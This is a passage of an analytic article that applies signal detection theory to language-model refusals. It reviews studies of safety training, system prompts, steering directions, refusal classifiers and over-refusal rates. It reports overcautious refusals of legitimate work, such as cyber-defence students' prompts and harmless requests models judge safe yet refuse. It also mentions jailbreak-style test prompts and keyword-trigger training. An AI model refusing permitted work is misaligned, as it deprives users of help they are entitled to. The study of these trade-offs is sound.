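The threshold is 1/2 without a margin and approaches 1/3 as Δ grows. Under the cost rule, adding a margin amounts to treating a harmful answer as at most twice as bad as a false refusal, because a margin can at most double the initial push from a pair. This can still make a large difference for borderline requests. With p = 0.4 and β = 0.1, training without a margin divides the odds of refusing by about 58, while training with a margin of 10 multiplies them by about 1,000.

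Swapping the pairs mattered more than the margin. Adding a margin of 10 to DPO on the unswapped helpfulness pairs raised the share of harmless responses from 38.6% to 51.6%, whereas SafeDPO, which swaps the pairs, reached 97.2%. Its share stayed high for every margin from 0 to 20. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful, which Kim and colleagues attribute to constantly lowering the probability of unsafe replies. Other researchers have found that this can make a model's text degenerate.

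On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no unsafe responses to the harmful prompts but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe ones. The Safe RLHF model gave harmful responses to 15.5% of the harmful prompts and refused 3.2% of the safe ones. SafeDPO therefore gives 15.5 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests but 9.2 more false refusals per 100 harmless ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, SafeDPO is the better choice as long as a harmful answer is at least 0.6 times as bad as a false refusal. If only 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer has to be at least about 59 times as bad as a false refusal for SafeDPO to be the better choice.

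That second figure is probably higher than the false refusal rate in ordinary use, because XSTest's safe prompts are meant to look dangerous. Kim and colleagues tested only one margin on XSTest, so it is unclear how many of the false refusals come from the margin and how many from the swapped pairs.

### When a higher penalty makes a model less safe

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive SafeDPO's margin from an explicit price for harm. They subtract a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe output:

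r_safe(x, y) = r(x, y) − C · s(x, y)

Here, s is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. Under the best policy for this reward, the penalty C multiplies the odds of a safe output over an unsafe one by e^(C/β). With β = 0.1, a penalty of 5 multiplies them by about 5 × 10^21. In theory, even a small penalty should almost eliminate unsafe outputs, and a larger one should make little further difference.

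Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty C, from 5 to 50, on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Small penalties improved harmlessness only slightly. Harmlessness peaked at C = 30 and fell from C = 40 upwards, as did helpfulness.

Signal detection theory doesn't predict such a fall. A heavier penalty for harmful answers should lower the refusal criterion, and if d' stays the same, a lower criterion can't reduce the hit rate. If the model gives more harmful answers, then either it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or training has failed to lower the criterion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model avoids risky outputs too much. That could explain the loss of helpfulness, but more caution alone shouldn't make the outputs more harmful.

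The way C enters the loss may be responsible. SafeDPO's loss, a special case of BSO, limits the weight of any pair to 1, but the version of BSO in this experiment has no limit. A pair of equally safe outputs starts with a weight of 0.5, while a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser starts with a weight of about e^(1.2 · C)/4, which is about 100 for C = 5 and 10^15 for C = 30. Training caps the overall size of each update, but these pairs still far outweigh the others in the same batch, including those that teach the model to be helpful. C therefore determines which examples the model learns from, as well as how heavily harm is penalized.

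This doesn't explain why the decline begins at 40, since the other pairs should have almost no influence long before that. The result may also be noisy because it comes from a single small model. Nguyen and colleagues scored the harmlessness of all outputs together and did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests, so their sweep can't distinguish a badly placed criterion from a loss of discrimination.

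## Has the threshold moved, or has discrimination improved?

Any study that reports only one refusal rate has the same problem as the sweep by Nguyen and colleagues. Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and training raises the harmful refusal rate to 90%. If the model still refuses 5% of harmless requests, its sensitivity (d') has risen from 2.2 to 2.9. If it now refuses 19% of them, d' is still 2.2, and the model has only become more likely to refuse both kinds of request.

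Accuracy hides the difference too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on When2Call, which tests models on when to call a software tool. The models' balanced accuracy was almost the same, 65% for gemma-2-9b and 64% for Phi-3.5-mini. But Gemma rarely called a tool, even when it should have, while Phi called one on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

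### Estimating d' and c from two test sets

Estimating both quantities takes a set of harmful prompts, a set of harmless ones, and one definition of refusal for both. Written out in full, the half-case correction for rates of 0% and 100% is:

H = (harmful prompts refused + ½) / (harmful prompts + 1)

FA = (harmless prompts refused + ½) / (harmless prompts + 1)

Researchers apply this to every rate, not only the extreme ones, and then use the formulas for d' and c as before.

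The correction makes the highest possible d' depend on the number of prompts in the test. A model that makes no errors gets a d' of 6.0 on a test with 600 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, but 3.6 on one with 8 harmful and 20 harmless prompts.

Sampling error is also larger than one might expect. If a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones on a test the size of XSTest (200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts), the 95% margin of error is about ±0.35 for d' and ±0.18 for c. The margin for c is half as wide because its formula halves the sum of the two z values, so the same experiment can detect smaller changes in c than in d'.

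A change in c can also mislead by itself, because c is measured from a midpoint that moves when discrimination improves. In the opening example, c falls from 0.56 to 0.18 even if the model still refuses exactly 5% of harmless requests. The harmful curve has moved away from the cut-off and shifted the midpoint, while the cut-off has stayed in the same place relative to the harmless curve. Reporting the two raw rates next to d' and c helps prevent this misreading.

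### What a system prompt changes

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these formulas to 13 models. They tested the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity. The vague version only named the priority, the explicit version also stated when it applied, and the most detailed version added instructions for uncertain cases.

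The kind of prompt affected c much more than d', with a partial η² of 0.286 compared with 0.080. (Partial η² is the share of variation a factor explains after removing the variation due to other factors.) All 13 models had a lower c with "refuse" prompts (0.30 on average) than with "answer" prompts (0.55). Clearer prompts also lowered c, from 0.51 for vague ones to 0.36 for the most detailed, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

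The η² values exaggerate the contrast, partly because d' is a noisier measurement. Average d' was 2.46 with "answer" prompts and 2.25 with "evidence" prompts, and that difference of 0.21 is nearly as large as the 0.25 difference in c. But the change in c affects behaviour more. For a model with a d' of 2.36, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the hit rate from about 74% to 81% and the false alarm rate from about 4% to 7%. Raising d' from 2.25 to 2.46 increases the hit rate by about three points and lowers the false alarm rate by about one. So these prompts did mainly change how readily the models refused.

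Differences between models were far larger than between prompts, with a partial η² above 0.9 for both quantities. Average d' ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra had 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.88, but I wouldn't rank the frontier models on these figures. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested those three on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each, compared with 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest for the ten open-weight models. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models are unsafe, so a single extra miss can lower d' by 0.6. Repeating the requests under many prompts gives more responses but doesn't enlarge the sample of requests.

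A second limitation is the judge. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test, sorted the responses into six types without seeing the requests:

- compliance;
- refusal;
- clarification, or asking for missing information first;
- safe help, which declines the unsafe part and offers an alternative;
- hierarchy preservation, or following higher-priority instructions when instructions conflict;
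- source isolation, or treating quoted text as material to read, not as instructions.

One human rater checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the final labels on 69% of them. Agreement was good for refusals (18 of 21) and poor for safe help (5 of 27). The judge labelled most of the other safe help as compliance, but it labelled six cases as refusals, and those six affect d' and c.

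Counting everything except a refusal as an answer also hides useful behaviour. "Clarify" prompts raised the share of clarifying responses from 32% to 47% across all the tests, and "safe help" prompts raised safe help from 2.8% to 6.8%. If a model responds to a dangerous request by asking what the user means or offering a safe alternative, the response is counted as a miss even though it hasn't helped anyone do harm.

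Even an input with no content can move the criterion. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that a blank image clearly shifted it in 17 of 22 model settings, towards more refusal in 10 and less in 7.

### Moving the criterion in the weights

Prompts and images leave a model's weights alone. To find out whether training can move a criterion without changing sensitivity, Dong and colleagues studied a related decision, which is whether an action is worth taking. They first built a scale of evidence with a fixed zero. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A state v gives the distance from normal, and m is the tool's effect:

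evidence = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has a state of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to normal, so the evidence for using it is +2. In a dangerously wet room, with a state of +3, the same humidifier moves the state 2 further from normal, so the evidence is −2. The right answer is "yes" whenever the evidence is above zero. Language models estimated what each tool does, and a fixed rule computed the answers from those estimates.

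They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(a · (evidence − τ))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion, τ, is the level of evidence at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. A positive τ means the model holds back when it should act. Unlike the zero point of c, that of τ doesn't depend on which questions are in the test.

Of 44 open models, 21 had a well-determined criterion with their reasoning mode off, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act. Model size didn't explain the reluctance, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

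The curve fits only roughly, however. The models' answers depended on whether the evidence was positive or negative but hardly at all on how strong it was. The median model said "yes" to 43% of actions with evidence of +1 and to 46% of those with +3. For 9 of the 21 models, the rate never reached 50%, so the crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore rely on the sign and rank of τ, not its exact size.

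For the training experiment, they found a direction in the internal activity of each of four models that separated its "yes" answers from its "no" answers. Adding that direction while the model runs, known as steering, makes it more likely to say "yes". They then trained an unsteered copy of each model to reproduce the steered model's answer probabilities on 940 questions. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers. The table gives the results on held-out questions.

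| Model | a, before | τ, before | a, steered copy as teacher | τ, steered copy as teacher | a, correct labels | τ, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 2.33 | 0.55 | −2.11 | 1.09 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 2.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 3.47 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.08 |

Copying the steered model moved the criterion τ a long way, while copying a model steered in a random direction moved it at most a fifth as far. No model's sensitivity a changed significantly, but this doesn't show that sensitivity stayed the same. A stricter test ruled out a change in a of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but was inconclusive for the other two models.

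Accuracy rose by only one to five points, as one would expect if a high acceptability threshold had fallen without any improvement in discrimination. Training on correct labels raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

Correct labels also moved τ close to zero. Signal detection theory predicts this, because the main question set has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and both kinds of error count equally. But part of the shift comes from better discrimination. Dong and colleagues found that τ is roughly proportional to c/d', so if d' grew in proportion to a, the gain in Qwen3-8B would have lowered τ from 2.33 to about 1.0 with no change in c.

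The shift in criterion carried over to six other tests, in all 23 scored combinations of model and test. On tests with yes-or-no answers, much of the shift may be a new tendency to say "yes". But on two tests without such answers, the models still moved further towards acting than models trained only to favour "yes". The gain in sensitivity (d') from correct labels did not carry over. On the other tests, d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels changed it by similar amounts.

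The experiment shows that training can move a criterion while changing little else, but it does not show that training can do this for refusals. Deciding whether to act and deciding whether to refuse both involve trading one kind of error against another. Refusing corresponds to holding back, so a high τ is like a low refusal criterion. But the humidifier question involves no suspicious user and no harm that the model would be helping to cause, and no rule can compute how harmful a request is. The two decisions also seem partly separate inside the models. In three of the five models that the researchers steered on When2Call, the steering direction kept more than two thirds of its effect after they removed the components associated with refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

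It also used neither KTO nor BCO. None of the KTO and BCO experiments described earlier reported refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, so d' and c can't be calculated for them.

### Contrastive refinement

Some researchers say their methods reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe, which would mean that discrimination has improved. Readers can check this claim against the published error rates.

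*Discern Truth from Falsehood* starts from the observation that ordinary safety training increases refusals of both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. Lu, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt. When training makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt, it also becomes more likely to refuse another, in proportion to a measure of their similarity. They found that this similarity was high and that ordinary training hardly changed it.

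Their remedy, contrastive refinement, comes before the safety training. It adjusts the model to move its internal representations of 500 harmful prompts away from those of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Like training on matched pairs near the boundary, it relies on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it doesn't need answers to them. The safety training itself is unchanged and uses 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals.

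The table compares three procedures. The second adds the XSTest prompts to the safety training as ordinary examples, without the refinement stage. The false alarm rate is the average over four test sets, excluding XSTest because its prompts were used in training.

| Model | Training | Hit rate (safe responses) | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 22.5% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
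| Qwen2.5-1.5B | With XSTest prompts | 77% | 22.5% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive | 81% | 11.8% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 95% | 28.0% | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With XSTest prompts | 95% | 22.5% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive | 94% | 12.0% | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 93% | 18.3% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | With XSTest prompts | 91% | 18.3% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
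| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive | 91% | 8.5% | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Discrimination improved in all three models, and the extra prompts alone don't explain the improvement. The criterion also rose, so part of the drop in over-refusal in the two larger models came from refusing less readily, which lowered safety by one or two points.

As in part of the study of political prompts, the hit rates count safe responses, not refusals. If the contrastive models refused about 85% of the harmful prompts, and the ordinary ones refused as often as the table assumes, the gain in d' would disappear for both larger models. For the smallest model, the gain would disappear only if the contrastive version's refusal rate were as low as 56%. General ability also declined slightly. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 45% to 39%.

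### Refusals without the refusal phrase

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, removed stock openings such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" from training refusals and kept the reasons that followed. For example, the response to a question about blowing up a house warns about danger and the law. They fine-tuned base models on 256 such responses and 1,024 general examples.

They measured harmful compliance on two groups of test sets. The first group, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, contains direct requests. The second has four harder sets, which include prompts designed to get around a model's training. The table averages the results within each group and uses the same false alarm rate, from XSTest and OKTest, for both.

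| Model and training | False alarm rate | Hit rate, direct | d' | c | Hit rate, harder | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrase and reason | 60% | 98% | 1.8 | −1.2 | 80% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reason only | 35% | 96% | 2.1 | −0.7 | 80% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-7B, phrase and reason | 48% | 99.5% | 2.6 | −1.3 | 84% | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Mistral-7B, reason only | 24% | 95% | 2.4 | −0.5 | 85% | 1.7 | −0.2 |

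On the harder prompts, both models refused about as many harmful requests as before and far fewer harmless ones, so discrimination clearly improved. On the direct prompts, the criterion rose in both models, but d' rose only for Llama. Mistral's d' appears to fall, but the drop isn't reliable because its initial hit rate is so close to 100%. If the true rate was 99% instead of 99.5%, d' didn't change.

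Two further experiments suggest why the phrase matters. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!", which has nothing to do with safety, in front of every reason, the Llama model's compliance with harmless prompts fell from 65% to 45%. A fixed opening seems to cause some of the over-refusal whatever it says. In the second experiment, they added the refusal phrase only to responses to harmful requests that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as those about photography, fell from 88% to 72%, while most other categories changed little. The model had partly learned to refuse a keyword, and moving a threshold can't fix that failure of discrimination.

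### If the two curves have different widths

All these values of d' assume that evidence varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the equivalent assumption for factual questions. Three models answered trivia questions in 168,000 trials, and the evidence was the average log probability of the words in each answer. In z units, the ROC curves had slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, whereas equal variance would give a slope of 1, so the evidence varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. The slopes were lower in the two assistants than in the base model.

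Nobody knows whether refusals have similar slopes, but we can use the figures to roughly check the two methods above. If only the cut-off moves, the change in z(H) divided by the change in z(FA) equals the slope of the curve. For contrastive refinement, that ratio is 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.29 in Llama. Both are well below any slope Cacioli measured, so a shifted cut-off is unlikely to explain the change. In the smallest Qwen model, hits rose while false alarms fell, which cannot result from a shift along a single curve.

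The evidence for training on reasons alone is mixed. On the harder prompts, the ratio is about zero or slightly negative in both models, so a shift in the threshold does not explain the improvement. On the direct prompts, the ratio is 0.46 for Llama, just below Cacioli's range, so most of that gain could come from the model refusing less readily.

Unequal widths would also affect the study of system prompts. With a slope of 0.6, raising c from 0.30 to 0.55 increases the calculated d' by about 0.13 even if discrimination is unchanged. "Answer" prompts had the highest c, so some of their apparent advantage in d' may be an artefact.

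Cacioli also found that an intervention meant to move only the criterion can change measured sensitivity. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, shifted the criterion as expected. It also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, although the models got fewer questions right. Changing the payoffs in a human experiment leaves the stimulus the same, but changing the temperature may change the model's answer, which is where the evidence comes from.

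### The same model on different tests

The zero point of c depends on the test prompts as well as the model. For Llama trained on phrases and reasons, c is −1.2 with the direct harmful prompts and −0.5 with the harder ones, although the model and its responses to harmless prompts are the same in both cases. Harder harmful prompts look more like harmless ones, so the midpoint between the curves, where c is zero, moves towards the harmless side, and the same cut-off appears to require stronger evidence of harm.

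Changing the harmless prompts has just as large an effect. Claude Opus 5's refusal rates on HarmBench and FalseReject, given earlier, work out to a d' of 1.2 and a c of 0.4. Replacing FalseReject with Anthropic's benign requests raises d' to 3.4 and c to 1.4. Because both values depend on the prompts, neither pair is the model's true sensitivity or criterion, and c is useful mainly for comparing versions of a model on the same prompts.

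A fixed scale such as the one for tools doesn't solve this completely, because a model that is reluctant in one kind of task isn't necessarily reluctant in another. Dong and colleagues found that a model's τ was almost unrelated to its c on three of four outside tests, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.19. Sensitivity carried over better, with correlations of about 0.7 on three of the four.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. Here d' measures how well the predictions separate the requests a model refuses from those it answers. It ranged from 2.4 to 3.5 overall, but only from 0.5 to 2.1 for requests that a model refused some of the time. A test with many borderline requests therefore tends to give a lower d'.

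When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals as refusals, prediction accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models but by only 0.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. The Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another, while Llama usually either refuses or complies. Llama ranked above GPT-5.2 only under the stricter definition, although none of the models had changed.

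## When one threshold is too simple

Calculating d' and c from two refusal rates rests on four assumptions about how a model decides:

- The model uses one kind of evidence, which is how harmful a request looks.
- It applies one cut-off to that evidence.
- It has two possible responses, refusing and answering.
- It alone decides whether the user gets a refusal.

None of these is strictly true of current assistants. The formulas can still describe how often a system makes each kind of error, but they are less reliable for explaining why it makes them.

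### One kind of evidence

Network defenders use the same vocabulary as attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live systems in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. All the prompts had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a false alarm. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with evasive replies counted as refusals.

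The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the other prompts. The two groups probably also contain different kinds of requests, because Campbell and colleagues sorted existing prompts by keyword, although they call the groups semantically equivalent. Refusal rates by task ranged from 43.8% for strengthening a system's defences to zero for reading logs, with 34.3% for analysing malware.

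Saying "I'm on the blue team" or otherwise claiming authorisation didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a claim and 11.6% of those without. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the 21.8% fell to 13.7%, though part of that drop may be chance, since a model sometimes answers on a second try. The highest rate, 50.0%, was for prompts with both a keyword and a claim of authorisation, but judging by the published percentages, there were only ten such prompts, of which the models refused five.

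Low sensitivity alone could explain the keyword result, if words like "payload" make harmless requests look more like harmful ones. Authorisation may not need a second dimension either, even though permission should make a request safer, because attackers can claim permission too. About 6% of the students' prompts claimed permission. If 12% of attackers' prompts did, the claim would double the odds that a request was harmful, and refusing more often would be reasonable.

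Finding out would also require attackers' prompts. If claiming authorisation raised z(H) and z(FA) equally, it would have lowered the criterion. A larger rise for attackers would mean the models were using the claim as valid evidence, and a larger rise for defenders would mean the claim made the models worse at telling the two groups apart.

The single-threshold picture could hold even with a second dimension, because the likelihood ratio in the cost rule is one number, however many cues go into it. Campbell and colleagues found that a classifier could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.827. Keywords and authorisation claims alone gave 0.572, barely better than guessing, but only about 5% of the prompts contained a keyword. So a single score can predict many of the refusals, although a score fitted to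 refusals needn't measure harm.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first token, harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused looked more like the harmless prompts it answered, but at the second they looked more like the harmful prompts it refused. The model seemed to represent these requests as harmless and then refuse them anyway.

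The researchers derived a "harmfulness direction" from the first point and a "refusal direction" from the second. In Llama 2, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction to the model's activity could make it refuse harmless requests.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The two directions clearly have different effects, but the refusal direction may only make negative words more likely. A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*,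 raised a similar objection, pointing out that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. The researchers conceded that the effect might be this shallow.

If recognition and refusal are separate stages, a model can fail at either. This could explain why the KTO model in Haldar and colleagues' experiment answered so many harmful prompts even though its internal activity separated harmful from harmless prompts well.

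The balance between failing to recognise harm and failing to act on it seems to differ by model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) used a classifier to help models refuse harmful requests in languages with little training data. The classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered and 50.3% of those that Llama did, but only 6.3% for Gemma. Most of Qwen's remaining misses were therefore failures to act on a correct label, while most of Gemma's were failures to recognise harm. Both kinds of error were more common near the classifier's boundary, as we would expect with a single threshold.

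*HARC* (2026) again finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal. It fine-tunes models to couple them and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

Two stages still produce one hit rate and one false alarm rate, so d' and c remain valid summaries of behaviour, but they combine the effects of both stages. Suppose the internal evidence has a d' of 4, and the second stage adds random noise with 1.7 times the spread of that evidence. The measured d' would be about 2, the same as for a model with worse evidence and no added noise. The model with added noise needs a better link between recognition and response, while the one with worse evidence needs better recognition.

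### One cut-off

Earlier research traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found eleven directions, one for each category of prompt. Some categories involve harm, such as help with crimes, while others contain requests that are incomplete or that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, so they only partly overlapped.

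The researchers then strengthened each direction in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives Gemma's refusal rates at two strengths for four of the eleven directions.

| Direction learned from | Harmful refused, strength 10 | Harmless refused, strength 10 | Harmful refused, strength 30 | Harmless refused, strength 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 95% | 24% | 95% | 38% |
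| Harmless prompts that look dangerous | 96% | 24% | 95% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 95% | 22% | 98% | 66% |
| Professional advice | 94% | 29% | 98% | 82% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 30 increased correct refusals from 94% to 96% and false refusals from 23% to 55%, averaged over all eleven directions. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses, and that they differ mainly in how the model words the refusal.

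The results support a shared mechanism, since a direction learned from incomplete requests also makes a model refuse harmful ones, but they don't show that every direction moves the same cut-off. If they all did, two directions with the same hit rate would also have the same false alarm rate. At strength 30, the first two directions in the table both have a hit rate of 95%, but their false alarm rates are 38% and 65%. With only 100 harmful prompts, the true hit rates could differ by several points. At the highest strengths, the directions look alike only because the models refuse almost everything.

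The test set also limits what we can conclude from these rates. Joad and colleagues chose prompts so that each unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones, so each model's d' starts at zero by design. Gemma's rates at strength 10 are hard to reconcile with that starting point, so only comparisons between directions or strengths are informative.

By contrast, removing the direction learned from general safety refusals eliminated only 12.5% of Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts and 1.8% of Gemma's. Removing a direction built from all eleven categories eliminated 87.1% of Qwen's and 81.1% of Gemma's. A model may therefore have several partly independent checks, any of which can trigger a refusal.

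When a model applies several checks, a change in one cut-off can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose a harm check refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and an independent check for risky professional advice refuses 20% and 5%. Together they refuse 84% and about 10%, which gives a d' of 2.3 and a c of 0.15. Switching off the advice check raises d' to 2.5 and c to 0.4, even though the model is no better at recognising harm than before.

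*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks, whereas over-refusals depend on the task and involve more dimensions. Removing the shared direction to reduce over-refusal harmed safety more than it helped. Moving a single cut-off could have the same problem. A method that took the task into account was much more precise, so the model had useful information that moving one cut-off would not use.

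Treating a change in bias as a shift of one cut-off can still be a fair approximation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on general judgements, not refusals. Attempts to bias a model's answers mainly moved its criterion, while d' changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The change in d' was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons, so the approximation isn't exact. An error of 0.14 matters little when d' differs by 1, but it could account for many of the smaller improvements that papers report.

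### Two responses

The measured refusal rate can depend heavily on whether partial answers count as refusals. On the biology prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 30.2% of the time, or 47.3% if partial and non-responsive replies are included.

OpenAI has made partial help an explicit aim of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with a flaw in o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The model gave a full calculation when asked a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when asked more bluntly for the same information. It had been trained to judge the apparent intent of a request, which depends heavily on wording.

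Safe-completion training judges the output instead. A model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward:

r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's content policy has s = 0, a minor one has an intermediate value, and a compliant reply has s = 1. A refusal can score well on helpfulness if it includes an explanation and offers something useful, because indirect help counts. The user's intent still matters, so the policy calls for refusing even general information to someone who says they want to blow up a building.

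In terms of the cost rule, this reward gives each response its own cost. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful, and the three responses have these invented scores.

| Response | h | s if harmless | s if harmful | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.36p |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

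On a harmful request, a full answer gets 0.3 less reward than a refusal, and a partial answer gets 0.06 less. On a harmless request, a partial answer gets 0.4 less than a full one, and a refusal gets 0.7 less. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the full answer has the highest expected reward when p is below 62.5%, the partial answer when p is between 62.5% and 83%, and the refusal when p is above 83%. Without the partial answer, there would be one threshold at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 70%.

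These cut-offs are high because the reward can't fall below zero. A dangerous answer earns no less than a useless one, so a bare refusal with h = 0 could never beat answering. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, a refusal threshold of 10% would require the refusal to have a helpfulness score of 0.9. The grader's scores for refusals therefore partly determine how readily the model refuses.

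Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, because a bare refusal gets a 1 and a refusal with good alternatives can get a 3.

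Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, provided a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, also made mistakes that were less serious than o3's. Among unsafe replies to prompts related to biological weapons and other biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. With the same number of unsafe replies, GPT-5 would therefore have produced about a third as many serious ones. A hit rate that counts every miss equally wouldn't show this improvement. But GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides their safety training, so safe-completion training may explain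 only part of the improvement.

Signal detection theory can handle partial answers by placing two cut-offs on the scale of apparent harm. Researchers would calculate one pair of rates for refusals alone and another for refusals and partial answers together. This works if requests that get partial answers appear more harmful than those answered in full and less harmful than those refused, but it still ignores how harmful each answer is. Developers can also train a model to change what its refusals say without intending to change how often it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to preserve the refusal boundary while adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

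### One decision maker

A user may get a refusal that the model didn't write. Jordan distinguishes three layers: a classifier that can stop a request before or during the reply, the model's own refusal, and a filter that checks the finished output. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier accounted for 73.7% of Opus 5's measured over-refusals. Across all 7,664 prompts in the screen, the classifier blocked 794 and the model refused 790.

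This was unusual. GPT-5.6 sol had 146 policy blocks, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none from an input classifier. Safety filters blocked 2% of requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), another test of several models.

For Opus 5, both d' and c depend on which refusals are counted. The table uses HarmBench for harmful prompts and OR-Bench-Hard for harmless ones.

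| What counts as a refusal | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals, out of all prompts | 59.7% | 6.2% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Model's refusals, out of unblocked prompts | 91.3% | 7.5% | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Classifier's blocks | 34.6% | 17.4% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both together | 94.3% | 23.6% | 2.3 | −0.4 |

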